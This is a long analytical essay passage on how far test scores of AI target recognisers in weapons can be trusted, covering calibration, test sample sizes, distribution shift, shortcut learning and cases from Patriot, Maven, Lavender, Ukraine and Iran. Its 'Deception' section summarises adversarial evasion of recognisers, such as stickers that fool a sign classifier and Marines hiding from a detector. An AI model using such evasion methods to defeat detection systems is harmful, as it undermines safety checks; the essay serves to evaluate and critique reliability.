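Engineers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group labels with similar confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its labels that were right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the recogniser labels 1,000 images. It reports 99% confidence on 950 of them and gets 945 right, which is 99.5%. It reports 95% on the other 50 and gets 45 right, which is 90%. Its accuracy is 99%, and its expected calibration error is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5, or about 0.7 percentage points. The error is low even though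 the less confident labels are wrong twice as often as their confidence implies. The confidence scores are still useful, because a crew that held fire below 97% would avoid half the errors and give up only 5% of the labels.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. A recogniser that reports 99% confidence on every label may be perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the images show military vehicles. On a road where only 1% of vehicles are military, half of its "military" labels are wrong, even though it still reports 99% confidence in them.

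*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 500 models on three tasks: identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and detecting cancer in tissue samples. It scored each model on five properties: accuracy under familiar conditions, accuracy under changed conditions, resistance to deliberately manipulated images, calibration, and the ability to flag images unlike anything in training. The scores were largely independent, so high accuracy under familiar conditions was weak evidence about the other four properties. There were a few exceptions, but they seemed specific to one dataset.

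They also found that calibration often got worse when conditions changed, for example when the images came from cameras or hospitals that the model had not seen in training. This is a serious weakness for the munition, because its crew would rely on the confidence score most in unfamiliar conditions. The models tested were civilian and are now several years old, so the size of the effect may differ in a newer military recogniser. But its developers would need to measure its calibration under changed conditions, because they could not infer it from the 99%. Rabanser and colleagues similarly concluded that more capable AI agents are not automatically more reliable.

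### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that testers show the recogniser n images and it labels all of them correctly. If its true accuracy were exactly 99%, the chance of this would be 0.99ⁿ. The testers want that chance to be 5% or less, so that a recogniser no better than 99% would rarely pass. Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 images. If the recogniser gets them all right, statisticians say the result supports the claim "at least 99%" with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the test, which a recogniser with a true accuracy below 99% would pass less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this recogniser is good enough, which would also depend on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

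If the testers allow one mistake, the chance of either no mistakes or one must be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

If one mistake is allowed, testers need at least 473 images to support a claim of 99% with 95% confidence. They have to decide in advance how many mistakes to allow, because if they extend the test after every failure, poor systems will pass more than 5% of the time. To support a claim of 99.9%, they need 2,995 images with no mistakes. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n.

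A score of 99% is weaker evidence than a pass on such a test. If the munition's recogniser made ten mistakes on 1,000 images, the usual approximation, which Wiesbrock also uses, gives a range of 98.4% to 99.6% for its true accuracy. The score alone therefore does not show that the recogniser is right at least 99% of the time.

The test that permits no failures also rejects many good systems. A recogniser that is truly 99.5% accurate makes half as many mistakes as the standard allows, but it would pass the 299-image test only about 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a larger test that limits the risk of both passing a bad system and failing a good one. Testers would need about 3,130 images to distinguish a recogniser that is right 99.5% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time, with a 5% risk of either error.

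All these figures concern overall accuracy, which matters less to people on the road than the false-positive rate. When one vehicle in a hundred is military, 99% precision requires a false-positive rate of about one in 9,900. To demonstrate a rate that low, by the rule of thumb, testers would have to show the recogniser about 30,000 civilian vehicles and get no false positives. A random sample of 299 vehicles from the same road would include only about three military ones, far too few to show whether the recogniser can find its targets.

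Testers should therefore record which kind of mistake a system makes. Salako and Muhammad studied an assessor who judges a safety monitor for a self-driving car. The assessor begins with 90% confidence that the monitor meets a very strict target and needs to reach 95%. The monitor makes enough correct decisions in a row to get there, but then makes one mistake. If the assessor knows only that the monitor failed, a long enough further run of correct decisions can restore the assessor's confidence. If the assessor knows that the failure was a false positive, and knows only a lower limit for the total error rate, no further run will restore it. This is because, as far as the assessor knows, a monitor that meets the target might make only false negatives, and if so, a single false positive shows that this monitor does not meet it.

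That result depends on the most sceptical assumption the evidence permits, and it no longer holds if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error. It still supports Salako and Muhammad's broader conclusion that records without enough detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 299 holds only if the trials are independent. Three hundred frames from a video of one lorry amount to little more than one trial. Ten photographs of each of 30 vehicles are better, but still amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials.

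Some newer systems need repeated tests on the same input as well as tests on varied inputs. A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, can answer the same question differently each time, unlike the munition's recogniser. Armies may build decision-support systems on such models. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) gave language models identical prompts many times and counted harmful responses. Testing each prompt three times or fewer could miss failures that appeared with more repetitions. Estimated reliability was about 94.6% with the randomness setting at zero and 92.4% at the highest setting tested. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each run as an independent trial to estimate how many failures to expect in sustained use. This is reasonable for one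 prompt, but even 1,000 runs of that prompt reveal little about how the model will respond to others.

The trials must also match the conditions the weapon will meet in use, in the same proportions. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini (1993) knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

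Even a properly random sample contains few cases from rare conditions. Suppose the sun is low in 2% of conditions, and the recogniser is right only half the time in them. About six of 299 random trials would have low sun, and the recogniser would get about three of those wrong. It would very probably fail the test, but the testers might not notice that the three mistakes had low sun in common. If a different recogniser passed all 299 trials, its six or so successes in low sun would support only a claim that it is right at least 61% of the time in that condition. Testers would need about 15,000 randomly sampled images to get 299 with low sun. They could instead take 299 photographs in the evening, but only if they already suspected that low sun mattered.

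The system must also stay the same after the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that repairing a fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Testers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the program for a long time without failure. The problem is greater with a neural network because engineers usually correct a mistaken label by retraining the network, which changes many weights at once and may alter labels that used to be right. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), writing mainly from the US Department of Defense, call for continued monitoring and periodic re-testing because both the system and its surroundings can change. They also acknowledge that testers may need more data than they can feasibly collect.

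Finally, the testers' labels have to be right. Corso and colleagues cite estimates of label errors in well-known image collections that range from 0.15% to about 10%, with 6% for ImageNet, one of the most widely used. If 6% of the munition's test labels were wrong, a perfect recogniser would score only 94%. To score 99%, a recogniser would have to match at least five wrong labels in every hundred images, so its score would partly measure how well it reproduced the labellers' mistakes. Labellers can check a photograph of a parked tank fairly easily, but they may never learn what a van in a drone video was carrying.

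### The limits of testing

Testers can collect 299 images, or even 30,000, but testing for much higher standards of reliability is impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this standard would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Even if engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and they would need several failures for a good estimate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same point for single runs of a program. To show a failure rate of one in a billion by random testing alone, testers would need about three billion runs without a failure.

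Littlewood and Strigini put the limit another way. If a program has run for some time without failing, say a thousand hours, and testers know nothing else about it, there is only a 50% chance that it will run that long again before its first failure. Finding and repairing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system they analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

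Engineers who test a bridge with a 40-tonne load can assume that it will hold 30 tonnes, because the stress rises steadily with the load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can't assume this of digital systems, because a small change in the input can produce a completely different output. Success on one image therefore does not guarantee success on a similar one. More than thirty years later, Strigini (2025) still wrote, in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that expensive analyses claiming accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

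A claim of 99% can still be tested despite these limits, and a munition does not have to be as safe as an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy also matters, and that a moderately dependable machine can reduce risk when it replaces people who often make mistakes. But the more often a munition is used, the lower its error rate needs to be. If an army expects it to classify 100,000 vehicles and wants fewer than one error on average, the error rate has to be below one in 100,000. To show that, testers would need the program to classify about 300,000 independent images from real conditions without a mistake, and collecting and labelling those images would be much harder than running the program on them.

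Developers might try to avoid so much testing by giving the weapon two recognisers and having it attack only when both classify a vehicle as military. If each wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same civilian vehicle once in 10,000 times. On the road with 100 military vehicles among 10,000, precision would rise from 50% to about 99%.

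However, programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which people separately wrote 27 versions of a program and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Suppose that each of the munition's two recognisers is perfect in 98% of conditions and wrong half the time in the same 2%, and that within this 2% their errors are independent. Both would then wrongly flag the same civilian vehicle once in 200 times instead of once in 10,000, and precision would be about 67%. A second recogniser still helps, but developers cannot calculate how much from the two accuracy scores. They have to test the pair together, and showing that joint errors are extremely rare takes as many trials as it would for a single system.

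Knowing how a program works can reduce the number of tests it needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that engineers can prove correct for most of its inputs, so they only have to test it on the rest. If the proof covers all but one input in a thousand, the program can fail on one in a million of the remaining inputs and still fail no more than once in a billion overall. The engineers then need about three million successful tests instead of three billion. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof may contain errors, and that the formal description it relies on may not match the real product and its surroundings.

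An engineer can apply this kind of reasoning to the older air-defence rule. If the sensors work, anything slower than the rule's speed limit is safe, and no one has to test every slow object to know this. Nobody can reason this way about the munition's recogniser, so its developers have to rely much more on trials, which support a claim of 99% only for the conditions the testers sampled.

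## Do test scores hold up in the field?

States have set numerical failure limits for some mines and cluster munitions since the 1990s, long before munitions used neural networks. Investigators checked one of these weapons on the ground after a war, so we can compare its test score with its performance in the field.

### Limits for mines and cluster munitions

Aircraft and artillery can scatter anti-personnel mines over land that nobody will fence or mark. The 1996 *Amended Protocol II* to the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons therefore requires, in its technical annex, that such mines self-destruct. Designers must build them so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up feature that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, and no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

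If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up has to disable 99% of those to leave only 1 mine in 1,000 active (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). That is plausible because a battery runs down whether or not the self-destruct mechanism has jammed.

The annex does not specify how many mines a state must test or on what kind of ground. Its percentages also do not cover the harm a working mine does, so a mine that meets both limits can still kill a farmer on its first day.

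Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter smaller bombs called bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill people years later. In June 2008 the US Defense Department ruled that from 2019 its forces could not use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* quotes a description of this requirement as "unwaiverable". But on 30 November 2017, 13 months before the ban was due to take effect, the deputy defense secretary signed a memo delaying it indefinitely, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017).

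Under the new policy, commanders may use munitions that exceed the 1% limit in extreme situations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017) notes that the policy sets no deadline for replacing them. The War Zone's *Here's What You Need to Know About the US Military's New Cluster* adds that the department will also accept bomblets that exceed the limit if they can disarm or destroy themselves within 15 minutes. The department still applies the 1% limit to new weapons but no longer requires old ones to meet it before they can be used.

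### The M85 in Lebanon

Israel Military Industries developed the M85 bomblet to reduce the number of duds. Its fuze should set it off on impact, and a self-destruct mechanism should set it off a few seconds later if the fuze fails. Ynetnews reported the manufacturer's claim that fewer than 1% became duds. British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed a dud rate of 0.74%. In a large Norwegian trial in 2006, 104 of 9,408 bomblets failed, or 1.11%.

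*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) estimates how many of the M85 bomblets Israel fired into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006 failed to explode. Its publisher, Norwegian People's Aid, was campaigning for a ban on cluster munitions, so the method deserves a close look. Israel had not released its firing records, so the researchers estimated how many bomblets had fallen on a site by counting the empty casings and base parts left by the artillery shells, each of which had carried 49 bomblets. Clearance teams searched for duds on and below the surface. The researchers added duds that others had already destroyed if they could establish where these had been.

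| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian trial | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| Lebanon, site 804 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Some of the researchers' choices lowered the failure rate they reported. At site 804, they assumed that four shells had opened, although three was more likely. They also excluded shells that had failed to open properly. At site 601 Alpha, three such shells left 43 more duds, and including those shells would have doubled the site's failure rate to 25%.

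King and colleagues searched only places where somebody had reported duds. At the Norwegian failure rate, about 58% of shells would leave none to report, so the three sites may overstate the failure rate for all the M85s fired in Lebanon. The researchers did not claim to have found an overall average. At another site, a clearance organisation estimated a rate of only 1.5% to 3% after a brief inspection, though it expected a full search to find more duds.

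Still, this bias can hardly explain the whole difference. If M85s failed independently at the Norwegian rate, fewer than one shell in 50,000 would leave six or more duds, as the shell at site 601 Alpha did.

The Norwegian trial was large enough to measure precisely how often M85s fail on a Norwegian test range. It used more than 30 times as many bomblets as the 299 images needed to support a claim of 99%, and the usual approximation puts the true failure rate between about 0.9% and 1.3%.

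The range was flat and covered in hard gravel, which helps an impact fuze to work, so the trial hardly tested the self-destruct mechanism. Only 35 bomblets armed themselves and then failed to explode on impact, and the mechanism set off 26 of them. On soft or overgrown ground, many more would have depended on it. The failure rate also depends on the firing charge, because a stronger charge makes the shell spin faster, which damages more bomblets. The rate at the strongest charge in the trial was 1.47%, and some armies, including Israel's, have guns that can use an even stronger charge.

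In other respects, Lebanon was an easy test. The ground was mostly hard, and professional Israeli crews fired from home territory without being shot at. The M85 did fail less often than the older American bomblets used in Lebanon, as its designers intended, but its failure rate at these sites was about ten times the rate in the trial. King and colleagues conclude that current tests may have "little or no utility" for predicting the danger to civilians after a war, which is a little too sweeping given the improvement over the older bomblets.

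Norwegian People's Aid has since reissued the study. Its *Notice of Re-Release* rejects the claim that any manufacturer can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat, and points out that even this rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon.

### Duds and recognition errors

A mechanical failure usually affects one bomblet at a time. King and colleagues examined duds and found crimped fuzes, torn ribbons and damage from fragments of other bomblets. A torn ribbon on one bomblet doesn't affect a bomblet in another shell. Some causes, such as a fast spin, affect many bomblets at once, but engineers can find them by taking duds apart and comparing firing charges.

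Every munition runs a copy of the same recognition software, so they all share its errors. If an army launches 100 loitering munitions, each with a 1% chance of mechanical failure, it should expect about one to fail. But suppose the software labels white water tankers "military" when it sees them from a certain angle. If all 100 munitions fly over roads that water tankers use, all 100 could make the same mistake. Engineers call this a systematic error, because it recurs whenever the same conditions do.

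The consequences also differ, because a dud fails to explode and endangers whoever finds it later, while a false positive sends a working warhead into a civilian vehicle. Software has the advantage that engineers can correct a known fault in every copy at once, whereas clearance teams have to find and destroy duds one by one. But the engineers have to discover the fault first, and it leaves no physical defect, such as a crimped fuze, to help them locate it.

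### Unfamiliar conditions

The M85 worked the same way in Norway and Lebanon, and only the stresses on it changed. But a change in conditions can make the patterns a learned recogniser relies on useless. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the conditions in training or testing and those in use. In a collection of papers on autonomy, the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy, warns that recognition algorithms are reliable only in surroundings consistent with their training. Its example is a program trained on faces in profile against a black background, which might do worse if only the background colour changed.

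The best-known military example is a US Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on images from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Its operators then gave it images from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was about 90%.

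The 90% was the program's confidence and the 25% came from another test, though people often repeat them as a test score and a field result. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson described a change of sensor and did not mention combat. He gave only a rough figure and did not say how many images it was based on. Since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, nobody can tell from his account which change made the program perform worse.

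The experiment is still relevant to the munition. While the munition circles, its camera sees vehicles from the side and slightly above, but when it dives, the view steepens until a truck's wheels and doors are hidden and it looks like a rectangle. If the test photographs came only from circling flights, the 99% doesn't apply to the dive. A rule to hold fire at low confidence might not help, since the program in the experiment stayed confident while it was wrong.

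More varied training data would help, but armies often lack it. Defense One points out that developers of self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from any angle, while few people can photograph Russian or Chinese missiles that way. Developers therefore also use synthetic data, which are artificial images made from real ones. Viveros Álvarez objects in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) that such data often lacks accuracy because it only imitates the real thing. She also argues that any advertised success rate may be deceptive, because some systems learn from data that keeps changing. The munition's weights are fixed, but the traffic, the season and the enemy's equipment can still change where it is used.

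Training a weapon on varied data doesn't ensure that it will work everywhere if developers make the final adjustments using data from only one place. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes a weapon trained on images of many landscapes but checked only in temperate parts of Europe. If developers repeatedly tuned it to do well in those checks, its test scores would rise, but it might get worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical images.

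### Shortcuts

A change of background can hurt a recogniser only if the recogniser relies on the background. Researchers call reliance on accidental cues, such as the muddy tracks mentioned earlier, shortcut learning. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A network could therefore get most of these pictures right from the background alone.

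After ordinary training, the network labelled 97.3% of new pictures correctly, with results weighted to match the training mix. In the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, it was right only 60% of the time. An ordinary random test would have shown only the first figure. For a similar network trained to recognise tanks, the lower figure would be the relevant one if a war moved the tanks to a different background.

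The researchers raised accuracy in the worst combination to over 80% by concentrating the training on whichever combination did worst. This required knowing the background of every training picture. They knew that the background mattered because they had put it there. The munition's developers would not know in advance which cues mattered, and would have to label thousands of pictures for each cue they suspected.

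### Deception

Unlike the weather, an enemy will try to defeat a recogniser. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A program that recognised road signs then misread it as one particular other sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. A person would have seen a stop sign with some stickers on it. The researchers had full access to the program when they designed the stickers. An enemy may not have that access, but might gain it by capturing an unexploded munition.

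Simpler methods can work too. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent several days training a system to detect approaching people, using walking US Marines as examples. Eight Marines then tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. It took the Marines very little effort to look different from the training examples. Eight people are a small sample, though, and the story comes from one official's recollection.

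Decoys, an older form of deception, can exploit a recogniser that works as intended. In a US Army exercise in late 2020, soldiers used satellite images and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable tank stood in for a real target, so the identification was a success. In a war, the same result would waste a munition on a decoy. That is more a military problem than a humanitarian one, unless the enemy places decoys next to houses.

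An army might respond by training the recogniser to detect disguised enemy troops. If those troops travel in delivery vans, the army could have the recogniser classify vans as military on weaker evidence, but the munition would then attack more civilian vans. Viveros Álvarez similarly warns that a system could learn from enemy fighters' misuse of one school bus or ambulance to treat all such vehicles as targets.

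Deception also makes a test error rate less reliable as a guide to performance in the field. The munition's 1% error rate was measured on a test set and assumes that nobody chose the vehicles to cause errors. An enemy who finds one way to fool the recogniser can use it on every vehicle, and the error rate for those vehicles could approach 100%.

### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shows that a weapon can succeed at one task and fail at a closely related one in the same war. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classified incoming objects by rules about their flight, as in the older air-defence system described earlier, and did not use a neural network.

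A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The rules for recognising such missiles were broad enough to cover the path of the descending aircraft. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was probably also not working. Because the rules were written down, investigators could find the one the Tornado had matched and recommend changing it.

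Yet Patriot's performance held up in combat against the missiles it was deployed to stop. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. Even if all nine engagements succeeded, that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

The task force also explained why such a system could shoot down friendly aircraft even if its error rate was very low. So many aircraft and Patriot units were in the same region that batteries could potentially observe friendly aircraft millions of times. The task force added that the equipment for telling friends from enemies had already performed poorly in training exercises. In that respect the tests had predicted field performance quite well, and the army had gone to war without solving the problem.

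### Maven and Lavender

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, provides the longest-running public record of machine learning in military targeting. Its first programs recognised objects in drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that Maven's algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began.

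The journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a history of the project, describes the early deployments less favourably in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). In Somalia, the program analysed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off. It also marked far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using it. After a specialist helped to adjust it, the program detected a person hiding in bushes whom the analysts had missed. This won over some sceptics, but Manson says the system remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

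*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises a comparison, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time and the AI system Maven about 60% of the time. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. Bloomberg put its accuracy in snow below 30%.

The figures of 80% and 60% probably describe different images and tasks, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Maven had got worse since 2017. Maven's precision also can't be worked out from the 60% figure. The comparison is more informative about the human analysts, who were wrong 16% of the time. An advocate of machine targeting can fairly point out that a recogniser that was really right 99% of the time on the same images would be much better than they were, though Maven was not that accurate in 2024.

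Maven's users valued it for letting fewer people process the same number of targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people with its software matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war, according to an assessment quoted in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. That comparison is little evidence of how many of the targets are correct. CSIS writes that the system has "improved dramatically" since then, but gives no error rate.

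The most widely reported accuracy figure for a system that marks people comes from *"Lavender"*, an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. It is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said that at one point it had marked up to 37,000 people, and that the army approved its use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the program right about 90% of the time.

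The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. No outside body has published a check of either account.

If the officers' account is right, the 90% was the system's precision, since staff had checked names that the program had already marked. A list of 37,000 names would then include about 3,700 people marked wrongly. But the staff could only compare the program's answers with what the army already believed about each person, so the true error rate could be higher. The officers said the army went ahead knowing that about one name in ten was wrong, so they were not describing a system that fell short of its test score.

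### Ukraine and Iran

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use drones with some machine learning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout among the systems already deployed. The list does not include success rates, and manufacturers have published little that others can check.

Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) estimates that automatic guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Usually, a pilot selects a target on the screen, and software follows it and steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. The estimate does not come from a published trial, but the improvement is plausible because the software only has to follow an object for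 a short time, while the light, season and surroundings stay almost the same.

A hit rate of this kind measures whether the drone reaches what the pilot chose, not how often software would choose correctly by itself. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a person, and one cited the danger to civilians as its reason. The munition in the example has no pilot to choose the vehicle, so the 70% to 80% hit rate is not evidence that it would choose correctly. Maven has also processed images from this war, helping Ukrainian forces locate Russian equipment. Manson judges that it "still wasn't good enough" there, although American officers found the wider software very helpful.

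The 2026 war in Iran provided far more cases. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. Manson told Hendrix that by early April the US military had announced hitting more than 12,000 targets, though AI did not necessarily play a part in each. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British research institute RUSI, says that the United States had never carried out precision strikes at such a rate. GZERO Media (2026), describing Manson's reporting, says that adding language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that people's ability to verify them was eroding.

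None of these figures is an error rate. To calculate one, investigators would have to find out what was at each of thousands of sites when the weapon arrived. An error rate of 1% across 12,000 targets would mean 120 mistaken strikes, but nobody has published evidence of what the true rate was.

One strike that did receive close attention hit a school in Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. Drawing on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, it links the strike to old target databases and a missed note that the site was a school. A recogniser can label a building correctly from above and still miss what people use it for. Some targeting experts hope that more automation would help, for example by checking each target against public maps and flagging any conflict for human review.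 A higher score on test images would not have caught this error, but such a check might well have.

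## If the system is right, does it matter why?

Suppose the munition's score held up in the field, and its recogniser labelled 99% of vehicles correctly over a year of flights. Its makers still could not explain how it did so. Some philosophers see no great problem in this, because people rely on many things they cannot explain. Others want reasons, but for different purposes. A commander needs them to forecast what the munition will do on the next road. An investigator needs them to find out why it hit a minibus and who should answer for that. There is also a moral objection that anyone who kills must do so for the right reasons. A record of success can help the commander a good deal and the investigator a little, but it has no bearing on the moral objection.

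### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and researchers still cannot explain why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these cases to argue that doctors should not reject diagnostic software merely because it is opaque. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises physicians to avoid straightforward uses of such software and treats London's argument as the best objection.

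London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will carry a load because they understand nearly all the causes involved. Medical knowledge has many more gaps, and a plausible theory can do harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could, believing this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because those people developed cancer and died more often than the people who took neither. London concludes that an explanation is no substitute for a trial, and that choosing a less accurate program because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths.

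London would still confine each program to the task for which trials have shown it to be accurate, test it in varied settings, compare it with current practice and keep checking it in use. One of his examples is a neural network that estimated which pneumonia patients would die and ranked those with asthma as low-risk. This was correct for the records it had learned from, because doctors sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could do without intensive care would have put those patients in danger. In London's view, the error would be using the network for a task that nobody had tested. But people recognised the danger because a simpler program, trained on the same records, had learned a rule about asthma that they could read, and they knew enough medicine to find it odd.

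The comparison with drugs also has weaknesses. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, quotes the reply that the results of drug trials often carry over to ordinary practice, while a machine-learning program may do much worse in another hospital in the same city. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* suggests that X-ray machines are a better comparison. Only specialists may operate them, because users need some understanding of the machine to control how it can fail.

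The munition is more like the X-ray machine than like aspirin, because its performance depends on where and how people use it. An enemy will also adapt to defeat it. Doctors usually learn whether a patient recovered, but a crew may never learn what was in the vehicle it destroyed. London's argument does show that nobody should accept an explanation in place of a test. But the conditions he sets are harder to meet in war, because an army cannot run a trial in the place where it will next fight.

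### Reliability as a justification

Under reliabilism, a general theory in philosophy, a track record could be enough. The theory holds that a person has good grounds for a belief if a reliable process produced it, even if the person cannot explain the process. Most people know little about how their eyes work but are still entitled to believe that there is a table in front of them. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied this theory to computer simulations under the name "computational reliabilism", and Durán (2025) extended it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. He argues that people can justify relying on an algorithm without tracing the steps inside it, by using evidence from outside it. Scientists, for example, trust a microscope partly because they know how its makers calibrated it and because other scientists can check what they see.

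Durán, however, does not think accuracy is enough. His example is a program that classified people as criminals from their faces. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people whom courts had convicted or police wanted. The network scored 0.954, which Durán mistakenly takes to mean that it was right about 95% of the time. The figure is the area under an ROC curve, which means that if someone picked a random photograph from each group, the network would give the criminal's photograph the higher score 95.4% of the time.

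When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on photographs with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photographs rather than memorising them. Durán objects that the difference could not have been criminality, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and courts, and a face does not show that.

The munition's recogniser has the same weakness with delivery vans, which become military objectives only through their use. It might match 99% of the labels people gave to pictures of vans and still be responding to something other than how the vans were being used.

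Durán therefore asks for several kinds of evidence, which he calls reliability indicators. One is technical performance, which includes accuracy and how well a program tolerates changed conditions. Another is whether subject experts helped choose the program's concepts and data, and whether these fit what scientists already know. He also counts outside scrutiny, such as debate and attempts to reproduce the results. For Durán, reliability is a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, and a good record is only evidence of it.

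Computational reliabilism supports the claim that nobody has to read the recogniser's weights, but not that the munition's 99% score is sufficient, because the score is only one indicator of technical performance. Durán admits that he has not settled how to weigh conflicting indicators, so his work could give a weapons reviewer a list of things to examine but no pass mark. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions whether the theory can justify trust in opaque programs at all.

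*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the theory to people and AI working together. It claims only that reliability gives a user "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, meaning reasons that further information can defeat. An operator who sees a red cross on the roof of a truck that the system has labeled "military" has such information and can ignore the label. Once the munition is on its way, nobody may be able to notice the red cross.

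### Which cases are alike?

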